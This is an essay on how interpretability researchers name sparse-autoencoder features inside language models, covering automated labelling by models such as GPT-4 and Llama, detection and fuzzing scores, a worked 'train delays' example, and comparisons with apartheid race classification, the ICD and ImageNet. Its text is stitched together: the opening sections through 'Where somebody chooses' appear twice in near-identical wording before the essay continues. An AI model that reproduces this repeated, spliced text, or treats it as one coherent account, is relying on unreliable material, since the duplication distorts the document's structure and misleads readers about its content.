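# Whose categories get imposed when humans label the features inside neural networks

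## How does a feature inside a neural network get a name?

Interpretability researchers try to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. They extract many internal units, called features, from a network and give each one a label, a short description in ordinary language such as "plural nouns" or "deception". The label then stands in for the feature. People search by it, quote it in papers and consult it to find out what a model is doing. Sorting things under names can go wrong in well-known ways. Whether feature labelling goes wrong in the same ways depends a good deal on how the labels are produced, and most are not written by people.

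### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. In many layers, each number is the output of one neuron, a unit that does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary for general readers by the AI company Anthropic, contrasts the study of these networks with brain science, noting that researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input.

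The recordings are nevertheless hard to interpret one neuron at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Other neurons were also hard to interpret. One member of the team scored neurons on a scale that ran to 14, without knowing what kind of unit was on the screen. The median neuron got 0, meaning that the annotator could not guess what it represented.

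The usual explanation, still a hypothesis, is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons. A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If the network needs several thousand, the directions must overlap, so each direction involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) points out that, because overlap causes interference, this arrangement is worthwhile only if each property is rare, so that few are present at once. For example, most passages of text contain neither Korean nor an HTTP request, and hardly any contain both.

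### What a sparse autoencoder does

To undo the overlap, researchers train a second, much simpler network on the first one's activations. This is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It has an encoder, which turns an activation into a longer list of feature strengths, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the original activation from that list. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

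$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Here $x$ is the activation, a list of $n$ numbers. The list $f$ has one entry per feature, $m$ in total, and $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. $W_e$ and $W_d$ are the encoder's and decoder's tables of weights, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are fixed offsets, and training sets the values of all four. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The output $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction. The second equation starts from $b_d$ and adds each direction, scaled by that feature's entry in $f$. The full set of directions is called the dictionary.

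Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term adds up all the feature strengths, so every active feature increases the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how large the penalty is. Without it the task would have no useful answer, since 512 known numbers cannot in general determine 4,096 unknown ones. The task becomes feasible because nearly all of the 4,096 are zero. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that in typical dictionaries fewer than one feature in a hundred is active on a given input.

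The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had these dimensions, with 512 neurons rewritten as 4,096 features, and they trained it on 8 billion activations. The same annotator who could not interpret the median neuron gave the median feature sample a score of 12. However, the features reconstruct the layer's activations only approximately. When the researchers replaced the real activations with the reconstruction, they recovered 79 percent of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions. With a dictionary of 131,072 features, they recovered 94.5 percent. They advised readers to treat both figures with caution.

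The training objective makes no reference to human concepts. It rewards reconstructing the network's activations accurately while using only a few features at a time. Researchers hope this will produce features a person can recognize, and it often seems to, although some features still respond to several unrelated things. Training produces a numbered list of features. Feature 2,011, for example, has a direction and a strength on every token of any text run through the model, but it has no name until somebody gives it one.

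### From hand labelling to automated labelling

At first, people named a unit by reading the passages on which it fired most strongly and writing down what the passages had in common. Neuronpedia, now the main public directory of features, began by crowdsourcing descriptions of neurons, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*.

Dictionaries soon became too large for that. Kim and colleagues put the usual size at 16,384 to 262,144 features, and Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, note that the largest one in a 2024 Anthropic study had about 34 million. If a careful reader needed ten minutes per feature, the smallest of these dictionaries would take well over a year of full-time work, for a single layer of a single model, and the largest about 2,800 years.

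OpenAI found a way around this in May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write the descriptions (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). Nick Cammarata had the idea, and William Saunders worked out the first method of scoring the results. They applied it to all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2. OpenAI's announcement of the same title reported that a little over 1,000 neurons got a description that scored 0.8 or better, and that the vast majority scored poorly. However, neurons are hard for anybody to describe. Within five months Cunningham and colleagues, and then Bricken and colleagues, had applied the method to SAE features, where it did better.

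Paulo, Mallen and colleagues describe a later version of the pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They run the model over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature is active and how strongly. For each feature, they pick 40 activating examples, each a snippet of 32 tokens, and mark the tokens on which the feature fires. The original method, and many since, used only the strongest examples. They then give the snippets to the labeler, the language model Llama 3.1 70B, and instruct it to describe what the marked passages share. One feature fired on snippets about returning, circling back, retreating and regression, and the labeler described it as verbs and prepositions of movement, often movement back. Labelling a million features this way costs about 200 dollars.

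Another language model, or another copy of the same one, then tests the label. It receives the label and some text that the labeler did not see, and predicts from the label alone where the feature is active. Three versions of this test are in common use.

Bills and colleagues introduced the scoring method called simulation. The judge predicts how strongly the feature will activate on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Cunningham and colleagues report the scores of the first five features in one of their dictionaries. The label "legal terms and court case references" got 0.19, a label about the letter W got 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" got −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

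Detection requires less of the judge, who only has to say whether a whole snippet activates the feature. The score is usually the share of correct answers, so blind guessing scores about 0.5 when half the snippets are activating. Some researchers, including van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, instead report the probability that the judge ranks a random activating snippet above a random non-activating one. Chance is also 0.5 on this measure, but the two scores are not interchangeable.

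Fuzzing applies the yes-or-no question to individual tokens. The judge sees snippets with certain tokens marked and says whether those tokens fit the label. In one example from Paulo and colleagues, a feature's label, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognize the right verb once it was marked, but could not tell which passages would activate the feature. Both tests cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, which is the main reason they have spread.

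### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical feature responds to things happening later than they should. Its strongest examples in the corpus happen to come from railway news, so the labeler reads them and proposes "train delays". The judge receives this label and ten new snippets, five of which activate the feature.

| Snippet | Feature active? | Judge's guess | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8:14 train to Leeds is running twenty minutes late | yes | yes | yes |
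| Passengers stood on the platform waiting for the delayed express | yes | yes | yes |
| A signal failure held the morning train outside York | yes | yes | yes |
| Her library books were three weeks overdue | yes | no | no |
| The builders missed the March deadline again | yes | no | no |
| Snow forced the company to cancel the night train | no | yes | no |
| Add the onions and stir until soft | no | no | yes |
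| The committee elected a new treasurer | no | no | yes |
| He tuned the guitar by ear | no | no | yes |
| Rain will reach the north by evening | no | no | yes |

The judge gets seven of the ten answers right, so the detection score is 0.70. The label is too narrow, so the judge misses the library books and the builders and finds only three of the five activating snippets (a recall of 0.6). The label is also a little too broad, so one of the judge's four positive answers is a cancelled train that was never late (a precision of 0.75). "Lateness" might well have scored 1.0. The label "trains" would have led the judge to the same ten answers and the same 0.70, even though it leaves out lateness, the one thing the feature responds to.

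A score of 0.70 is ordinary by current standards. Paulo and colleagues report a median detection score of 0.74, with half of all features scoring between 0.63 and 0.85. Labels assigned at random scored 0.51. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a median of 0.75 for a different set of features.

### Where somebody chooses

The pipeline runs without supervision, but the people who set it up could have made different choices at several points.

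The people who label features choose the corpus, and a feature that never fires on it gets no label, whatever it may respond to elsewhere. Paulo and colleagues found that 15 percent of the about 131,000 features in one dictionary for Google's model Gemma 2 9B never fired on their 10 million tokens. On a collection closer to the text used in training, only 1 percent never fired.

Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, which is the number of features it contains. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three, and with 16,384 many more. Anthropic compares dictionary size to a knob that varies the resolution of the picture. Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty on active features and saw a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no kink in the curve to indicate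 the best setting. They took this as some evidence that no single decomposition is the correct one.

The choice of examples affects the wording of the label. Cunningham and colleagues showed the labeler five of the twenty strongest snippets, while Bricken and colleagues showed 49, including weak and random ones. Paulo and colleagues tried both approaches on the same feature. Given the strongest examples, the labeler described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given examples from the whole range, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the wide sample produced a confused label about prepositions and articles, while the strongest examples had produced a clear one about food and leftovers.

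GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama, Gemini and occasionally people have labeled features. *Circuit Insights*, a 2025 paper on alternative methods, argues against using a language model as the labeler because this explains one black box with another.

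## How does a feature inside a neural network get a name?

Interpretability research tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers extract many internal units, called features, from a network and give each one a label, a short description in ordinary language such as "plural nouns" or "deception". The label then stands in for the feature when people search for features, write papers or try to find out what a model is doing. Whether feature labelling shares the well-known problems of sorting things under names depends a good deal on how the labels are produced, and in most cases no person writes them.

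### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. In many layers, each number is the output of one neuron, a unit that does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary for general readers by the AI company Anthropic, notes that researchers studying an artificial network, unlike those studying a brain, can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the network's response to any input.

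The recordings are still hard to interpret one neuron at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Other neurons were also hard to interpret. One member of the team scored neurons and other units blind, on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the annotator could not even guess what it represented.

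The usual explanation, still a hypothesis, is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons. A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If the network uses several thousand, the directions must overlap, so each direction involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) points out that, because overlap causes interference, this arrangement is useful only if each property is rare, so that few are present at once. For example, most passages of text contain neither Korean nor an HTTP request, and hardly any contain both.

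### What a sparse autoencoder does

To undo the overlap, researchers train a second, much simpler network on the first one's activations. This is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It has an encoder, which turns an activation into a longer list of feature strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the original activation from that list as well as it can. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used:

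$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Here $x$ is the activation, a list of $n$ numbers. The list $f$ has $m$ entries, one per feature, and $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. $W_e$ and $W_d$ are the encoder's and decoder's tables of weights, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are fixed offsets, and training sets the values of all four. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The output $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, so the decoder starts from $b_d$ and adds each direction multiplied by that feature's entry in $f$. The full set of features is called the dictionary.

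Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term adds up all the feature strengths, which penalizes every active feature, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the task would have no useful answer, because 512 known numbers do not in general determine 4,096 unknown ones. The penalty makes the task feasible by keeping nearly all of the 4,096 at zero. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that in typical dictionaries fewer than one feature in a hundred is active on a given input.

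The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 features for 512 neurons and was trained on 8 billion activations. The annotator, who could not say what the median neuron represented, gave the median feature sample a score of 12. The dictionary reconstructs the layer's activations only approximately. When the researchers fed the reconstruction back into the model in place of the real activations, they recovered 79 percent of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions. With a dictionary of 131,072 features, they recovered 94.5 percent. The researchers advised readers to treat such figures with caution.

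The training objective rewards reconstructing the network's activations accurately from a few features at a time, without reference to human concepts. Researchers hope this will produce features that people can recognize, and it often seems to, although some features still respond to several unrelated things. Training produces a numbered list of features, which have no names until somebody supplies them. Feature 2,011, for example, has a direction and a strength on every token of any text run through the model.

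### From hand labelling to automated labelling

At first, people named features by reading the passages on which a unit fired most strongly and writing down what those passages had in common. Neuronpedia, now a large public directory of features, began by crowdsourcing descriptions of neurons, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*.

Dictionaries soon became too large to label by hand. Kim and colleagues put the usual size at 16,384 to 262,144 features, and Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, note that the largest in a 2024 Anthropic study had about 34 million. If a careful reader needed ten minutes per feature, the smallest of these dictionaries would take well over a year of full-time work, for a single layer of a single model, and the largest some 2,800 years.

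OpenAI got around this in May 2023 by having GPT-4 write the descriptions (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*). Nick Cammarata had the idea, and William Saunders worked out the first method of scoring the results. The team applied the approach to all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2. In its announcement of the same title, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons got a description that scored 0.8 or better, and that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Neurons, however, are hard for anybody to describe. Within five months, Cunningham and colleagues, and then Bricken and colleagues, had applied the method to SAE features, where it did better.

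Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a later version of the pipeline in detail in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the model over 10 million tokens of web text and record where and how strongly each feature is active. For each feature, they pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens that activate it and mark the tokens on which it fires. Earlier pipelines often took only the strongest examples, but this one samples from the whole range of activation strengths. They then give the snippets to the labeler, the language model Llama 3.1 70B, and instruct it to describe what the marked passages share. One feature fired on snippets about returning, circling back, retreating and regression, and the labeler described it as verbs and prepositions of movement, often movement back. Labelling a million features this way costs about 200 dollars.

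Another language model, or another copy of the same one, then tests the label. It receives the label and some text that the labeler did not see, and has to predict from the label alone where the feature is active. The common forms of this test are simulation, detection and fuzzing.

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation, in which the judge predicts the feature's strength on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Cunningham and colleagues report scores for the first five features in one of their dictionaries. The label "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, a label about the letter W scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

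Detection is a less demanding test, in which the judge reads a whole snippet and answers yes or no to whether it activates the feature. The score is usually the share of correct answers, so guessing scores about 0.5 when half the snippets activate the feature. Some researchers, including van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, instead report the probability that the judge ranks a random activating snippet above a random non-activating one. Chance is also 0.5 on this measure, but the two scores are not interchangeable.

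Fuzzing is a yes-or-no test at the level of tokens. The judge sees snippets with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Paulo and colleagues found a feature whose label, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognize the right verb once it was marked, but could not tell which passages would activate the feature. Both tests cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, so they are practical for large dictionaries.

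### A worked example

A hypothetical feature responds to things happening later than they should. Its strongest examples in the corpus happen to come from railway news, so the labeler proposes "train delays". The judge receives this label and ten new snippets, five of which activate the feature.

| Snippet | Feature active? | Judge's guess | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8:14 train to Leeds is running twenty minutes late | yes | yes | yes |
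| Passengers stood on the platform waiting for the delayed express | yes | yes | yes |
| A signal failure held the morning train outside York | yes | yes | yes |
| Her library books were three weeks overdue | yes | no | no |
| The builders missed the March deadline again | yes | no | no |
| Snow forced the company to cancel the night train | no | yes | no |
| Add the onions and stir until soft | no | no | yes |
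| The committee elected a new treasurer | no | no | yes |
| He tuned the guitar by ear | no | no | yes |
| Rain will reach the north by evening | no | no | yes |

The judge gets seven of ten answers right, so the detection score is 0.70. Because the label is too narrow, the judge misses the snippets about library books and builders and identifies only three of the five activating snippets (a recall of 0.6). The label is also a little too broad, so one of the judge's four positive answers is wrong, a cancelled train that was never late (a precision of 0.75). The label "lateness" might well have scored 1.0. The label "trains" would have led to the same ten answers and the same 0.70, even though it leaves out lateness, the one thing the feature responds to.

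A score of 0.70 is unremarkable by current standards. Paulo and colleagues report a median detection score of 0.74, with the middle half of features between 0.63 and 0.85. Randomly assigned labels scored 0.51. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a median of 0.75 for a different set of features.

### Where somebody chooses

Once it is running, the pipeline needs nobody. But people set it up, and at several points they could have set it up otherwise.

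Researchers choose the corpus, and a feature that does not fire on it gets no label, whatever it may respond to elsewhere. In one dictionary of about 131,000 features for Google's model Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15 percent never fired on their 10 million tokens. On a collection closer to the text used to train the dictionary, only 1 percent never fired.

Researchers choose the number of features in the dictionary. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three, and with 16,384 many more. Anthropic likens this setting to a knob that varies the resolution of the picture. Researchers also set the penalty on active features. When Cunningham and colleagues varied it, they saw a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no kink in the curve that would suggest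 a best value. They took this as some evidence that no single decomposition is the correct one.

The choice of examples affects the label's wording. Cunningham and colleagues showed the labeler five snippets out of the strongest twenty, whereas Bricken and colleagues showed 49, including weak and random ones. Paulo and colleagues tried both approaches on the same feature. From the strongest examples, the labeler described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. From examples across the whole range, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the labeler clearly identified food and leftovers from the strongest examples, but gave only a confused description of prepositions and articles from the wider sample.

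The labeler may be GPT-4, Claude, Llama, Gemini or, occasionally, a person. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that automated labeling uses one black box to explain another.

People also choose the labeler's prompt and how long a label can be, and they nearly always favor short labels. Paulo and colleagues ask for concise labels and forbid lists of possible interpretations. They think shorter labels are generally more useful, though their scores don't account for length. Since May 2025, the prompt for Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits*, an adaptation of the OpenAI method, has included instructions to be more concise and to omit openings such as "phrases related to". One feature in the directory, from a close relative of the SAE, is labeled only "explains" on Neuronpedia. OpenAI listed the restriction to short descriptions as a limitation of its method from the start, because some neurons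 may behave in ways that no short description can capture.

Van der Ben and colleagues varied the corpus, the sampled examples, the labeler and the phrasing of the label one at a time, and found that together these decisions accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the autoencoder did.

### Where the labels go

Most people who use a label had no part in creating it and find it in a directory. Neuronpedia, created by the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, hosts dictionaries from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and many smaller groups. Visitors can search 50 million features and other internal directions by how similar the label text is to their query, so the label determines whether a feature appears in the results. Each labeled feature has a page showing its strongest activating examples, the output tokens it makes more or less likely, and how often it fires. One page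 gives two labels, both about the name "Max", for a feature that is active on 0.010 percent of tokens.

Feature labels can change. In November 2025, Neuronpedia's *Fall update* announced new labels for many features in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models, after the site had written a new prompt for more recent labeler models. Any of those features may now have a different description under the same number.

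## What goes wrong when people classify things?

Sociologists and historians have studied how classification fails. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) examined the schemes that officials and professionals use for diseases, races and nursing work. They describe a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to get some kind of work done. Ideally, one consistent principle would govern the sorting, the boxes would not overlap, and everything within the system's scope would have a box. None of the working systems they examined met these conditions, and they doubt that any could.

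People have to use the systems anyway. When something does not fit, they may put it in the nearest category (a forced fit) or under "other" (a residual category). Where the scheme leaves room for judgment, they may fall back on their own habits and assumptions (labeler bias). Each of these problems has well-documented cases and suggests something researchers could check about feature labels.

### Forced fit

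Under South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950, the state assigned every person to one of four groups: White, Asian, Coloured (the official word for people of mixed descent) or Bantu (its word for black Africans). Under a companion law, a person's group determined where they could live and work. The census director made the original assignments from the 1951 census returns.

Apartheid's racial groups had no scientific definition. Officials settled doubtful cases by a person's appearance and by "general acceptance and repute". They studied profiles, felt earlobes and called barbers to testify about hair. In the "pencil test", police stuck a pencil in a person's hair and made the person bend down to see whether it stayed. Bowker and Star report that about 100,000 people applied for reclassification and few succeeded. The board that heard the applications was apparently too strict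 even for apartheid law, because the courts upheld its decision in only one of ten reported cases on the merits.

Racial classification under apartheid was unstable. Officials classed one twin as Coloured and the other as African. Vic Wilkinson, a jazz musician from Cape Town, received his fifth racial classification at the age of fifty, having married women of different groups and moved between neighborhoods. Sandra Laing was growing up with white parents when her white school expelled her, aged ten, for being Coloured. She could then legally live with her family only as a registered servant. After two years of appeals, officials reclassified her as white, but the parents at white schools still did not want her there. Bowker and Star use the word torque for what happens to a person's life when a formal category conflicts with their circumstances.

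They trace much of the trouble to people confusing two ways of categorizing. An Aristotelian category includes whatever meets its definition. A prototypical category has a typical example, and things belong to it to the degree that they resemble that example. South African law was supposed to provide definitions, but the people applying it, from judges to tram conductors, went by resemblance.

Feature labelling involves a similar switch. The labeler describes what is typical of the examples, and readers then tend to take the label as a definition of everything the feature responds to, as they might with "train delays" for the lateness feature. The pressure on the labeler comes from instructions to give one concise description, rather than from having to choose among four words.

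If forced fit also occurs in feature labeling, labels should match the examples that activate a feature most strongly but miss other things that activate it. A feature that responds to several unrelated things should often have a label for only one of them. A lower score on weak examples would not be enough to show this, because weak activations may be partly noise. Better evidence would be a group of weaker examples that share a clear description that the label omits.

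### Residual categories

Most classification systems have somewhere to put cases that don't fit their other categories. Staff at one South African hospital hesitated between the European and Coloured wards for an unconscious woman who looked to them like neither, and finally put her alone in a side ward. *Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) lists names for this kind of category on forms and surveys, including "none of the above", "not elsewhere specified", "don't know" and "incoherent". The cases grouped this way may have nothing in common. An "incoherent" answer may come from a respondent who has Alzheimer's disease, speaks another language, or is tired of surveys.

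The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which governments use to code causes of death, deliberately spreads out the cases that don't fit its other categories. According to Bowker and Star, who describe the tenth edition, "not elsewhere classified" appears throughout the scheme but never as a top-level category. This keeps uncertain cases from ruining the statistics for any single disease or region. The scheme also needs a code for deaths that local certifiers attribute to spirit possession, so the World Health Organization allowed the category "non-existent disease".

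What ends up in the residual category depends on the rule for giving something its own category. The standard list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand has 77 "not elsewhere classified" codes for occupations that too few people hold. Star points out that this makes "Prime Minister" a leftover. Counting cases is a reasonable rule for a labor survey but a bad one for anything rare and important. She gives the early years of AIDS as a more serious example. Doctors associated the disease with gay men, and one of its first names was "gay-related immune deficiency". Patients who did not match, such as people who had received blood transfusions, remained unexplained cases for several years. The category kept anyone from making sense of these cases, which were evidence that it was wrong.

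The obvious leftovers in a feature dictionary are the features with no label or with one that amounts to "unclear". Other leftovers are harder to spot, because a labeler that must write something can always write something vague. Cunningham and colleagues' label "actions performed by a subject or object" looks like a description, but it fits nearly any sentence in English and so works as an "other" category. The ICD spreads its leftovers among specific diseases, whereas a directory that leaves features unlabeled puts them all in one group, without distinguishing features that never fire from those that nobody could describe.

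If the unlabeled features are mostly inactive or noisy, little is lost by ignoring them. The analogy with Star's cases would hold if the unlabeled features differed systematically from the labeled ones, for instance by being rarer or more closely related to the model's output than to its input, and if changing some of them clearly altered what the model does.

### Labeler bias

Studies of death certificates repeatedly find that doctors favor certain causes of death and that the favored causes vary by region. When an autopsy is done, the findings often differ from the code on the form. Bowker and Star explain this partly by the workload. A 1927 manual on joint causes of death listed some 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations. Most physicians also find the form boring and clinically unimportant, so they do only as much as is practical.

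The best-known case in computing is ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labeled photographs that researchers have used since 2009 to train and test image recognition. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen (2019) examined its categories for people and found a young woman on a beach towel under "kleptomaniac", a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser" and a pregnant woman asleep in an airplane seat under "snob". Assistant professors and associate professors had separate categories, although a person's face doesn't show their academic rank.

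In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues, some of whom had built ImageNet, confirmed the problem. Twelve graduate students reviewed the dataset's 2,832 categories for people and flagged 1,593 as potentially offensive. The team judged that only 158 of the other 1,239 named something visible in a photograph. You can't see that somebody is a philanthropist, so pictures labeled "philanthropist" mostly show what annotators think philanthropists look like.

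The annotators were only partly responsible for these labels, judging by the procedure that Yang and colleagues describe. ImageNet's creators took their nouns from WordNet, a database of English words that dates from the 1980s, and typed each one into image search engines. They then showed the results to paid workers, along with the noun and its definition, and asked them to click on every picture that contained it. The word "kleptomaniac" therefore came from WordNet, and the photograph of the woman on the beach towel came from a search engine. The workers only agreed that the word fitted the photograph.

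Michael Lyons argues that Crawford and Paglen made a classification mistake of their own. They discuss JAFFE, a set of photographs of Japanese women posing facial expressions that Lyons helped create, as a training set for recognizing emotions. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020), Lyons replies that he and his colleagues made it to model how people perceive expressions, that others began using it for machine learning later, and that calling every image collection a "training set" is itself a taxonomic mistake. He also objects that Crawford and Paglen exhibited the faces without the women's consent. These objections do not justify the ImageNet labels, which Lyons himself calls bizarre and demeaning.

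ImageNet started with words and collected images for each one, whereas someone labeling a feature starts with examples and has to find the word. Bias can still enter through the vocabulary, the corpus that supplies the examples, or the labeler's judgment, and a useful test has to separate these. The simplest test keeps the feature and its examples fixed and changes the labeler. If the labels change too, something other than the feature is shaping them.

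Disagreement alone is weak evidence of bias, because careless labeling also produces it. Bias should show up as a pattern across many features, such as one labeler favoring grammatical descriptions and another favoring topics. Agreement doesn't rule out bias either, because labelers can share one. The workers who confirmed "kleptomaniac" agreed with one another, and language models trained on much the same text could also share a slant. To detect a shared bias, researchers need a check that doesn't depend on any labeler's opinion, such as testing whether the label predicts where the feature fires.

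| Failure | Human case | What to expect if feature labels repeat it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced fit | Race classification in South Africa | Labels match the strongest examples but omit other things that clearly activate the feature | Labels hold across the feature's whole range |
| Residual category | "Not elsewhere classified" in the ICD | Unlabeled and vaguely labeled features differ systematically from the rest, and some affect the model's output | The leftovers are mostly inactive or noise |
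| Labeler bias | ImageNet's categories for people | Labels shift in a consistent direction when the labeler changes and the feature does not | Different labelers give equivalent labels, which also predict activations |

### Where the analogy is weak

The South African cases are terrible because people could lose their jobs or have to leave their families over how they were classified. Nothing comparable can happen to a feature in a neural network.

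Features in a trained network do not respond to their labels. In *Making Up People*, an essay in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Ian Hacking argues that classifying people often changes them, which in turn changes the classification. He calls this the looping effect. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality in patients who at first had two or three personalities. Patients came to show the symptoms that doctors expected and then stranger ones, doctors added these to the standard picture, and within a decade the average patient had 17 personalities. Hacking describes such kinds of people as moving targets. By contrast, if somebody renames feature 2,011 in a trained network, it will fire on exactly the same tokens as before. A label may well influence what researchers do with a feature, including whether they decide to suppress it, but it does not change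 the feature directly.

Feature labels are much easier to check than the racial classifications made under apartheid. A lawyer who reviewed South Africa's race laws in 1960 concluded that the legislature was trying to "define the indefinable", and no measurement could have proved the classification board wrong about anybody. But a feature label makes predictions that a detection or fuzzing test can show to be wrong. Researchers can also change the feature's strength and see whether the model's output changes as the label would suggest.

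Correcting feature labels is also cheap. In 1997 the United States government decided to let people choose more than one race on the census and other federal forms. The change followed a march on Washington and met strong opposition from civil rights groups. Bowker and Star report a conservative estimate that it would cost several million dollars. Relabelling a whole dictionary of features costs a tiny fraction of that, but it corrects only the master copy. When ImageNet's managers withdrew the photographs of people in 2019, researchers had already downloaded them countless times, as Crawford and Paglen note. A feature label that already appears in papers and other people's software will be about as hard to recall.

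A list of feature labels may not be a classification at all. Bowker and Star distinguish a classification from a nomenclature, which is only an agreed set of names. Paris streets, for example, are named after battles, trees, politicians and intellectuals, and no principle connects the names. Feature labels are more like a nomenclature, because labelers write them one at a time in ordinary language, without a fixed list to choose from or a rule against overlap. Labelers therefore face less of the pressure that produced the worst cases of forcing things into categories that didn't fit.

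A wrong label can still do harm, even though there is no victim inside the network. Death certificates are a closer parallel than identity cards. Where certificates are public, a doctor may spare a family by recording syphilis as heart failure or a suicide as a stroke. This does not hurt the dead person, but it misleads people who later use the figures to plan medical services or study causes of death, and who have no reason to suspect the entry. Similarly, suppose an auditor searches a directory for features related to deception, and the most relevant one is labelled "dialogue in fiction". The auditor will miss it and may report in good faith that the model has no such feature. Labels passed between groups in this way are what Bowker and Star call boundary objects, things that several communities share but each uses for its own purposes.

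Death certificates also resemble feature labels in that there is usually a fact about why somebody died, and an autopsy can show that the ICD code is wrong. The ICD is probably the best guide to what might happen with features. Apartheid is a powerful illustration of classification going wrong, but it is probably the worst guide to features.

### Divisions in nature, or divisions for a purpose?

An old philosophical disagreement about what makes a category good underlies all these cases. Those who believe in natural kinds hold that the world already has divisions, such as those between the chemical elements, and that good categories follow them. Their opponents hold that people create the divisions to suit what they are doing, so a category can be better or worse for a purpose but not simply correct.

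Bowker and Star quote the linguist George Lakoff, who thinks most of us unknowingly hold a folk theory that things come in well-defined kinds and that there is one right taxonomy of them. Much of the evidence in their book contradicts this theory. The early International Classification of Diseases (ICD) had about 200 diseases because that was the most that would fit on the census sheets of the time. When a health insurer designed codes for medical procedures, doctors wanted fine distinctions so that they could bill for each procedure separately, while the clerks who typed in the data wanted a few broad categories. Crawford and Paglen go further and argue that there is no neutral vantage point for labelling images.

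Classifications can still be right or wrong. When biologists argue over whether rats and guinea pigs belong to one group, they are arguing about descent, and the animals either have a common ancestor that fits the grouping or do not. Hacking suggests that the answer can differ from one category to the next. He thinks there were no multiple personalities in 1955, but finds it absurd to say that there were no people with high-functioning autism in 1950, although nobody could yet live under that description. Bowker and Star take no position on whether categories are real or constructed, and ask what they do in practice.

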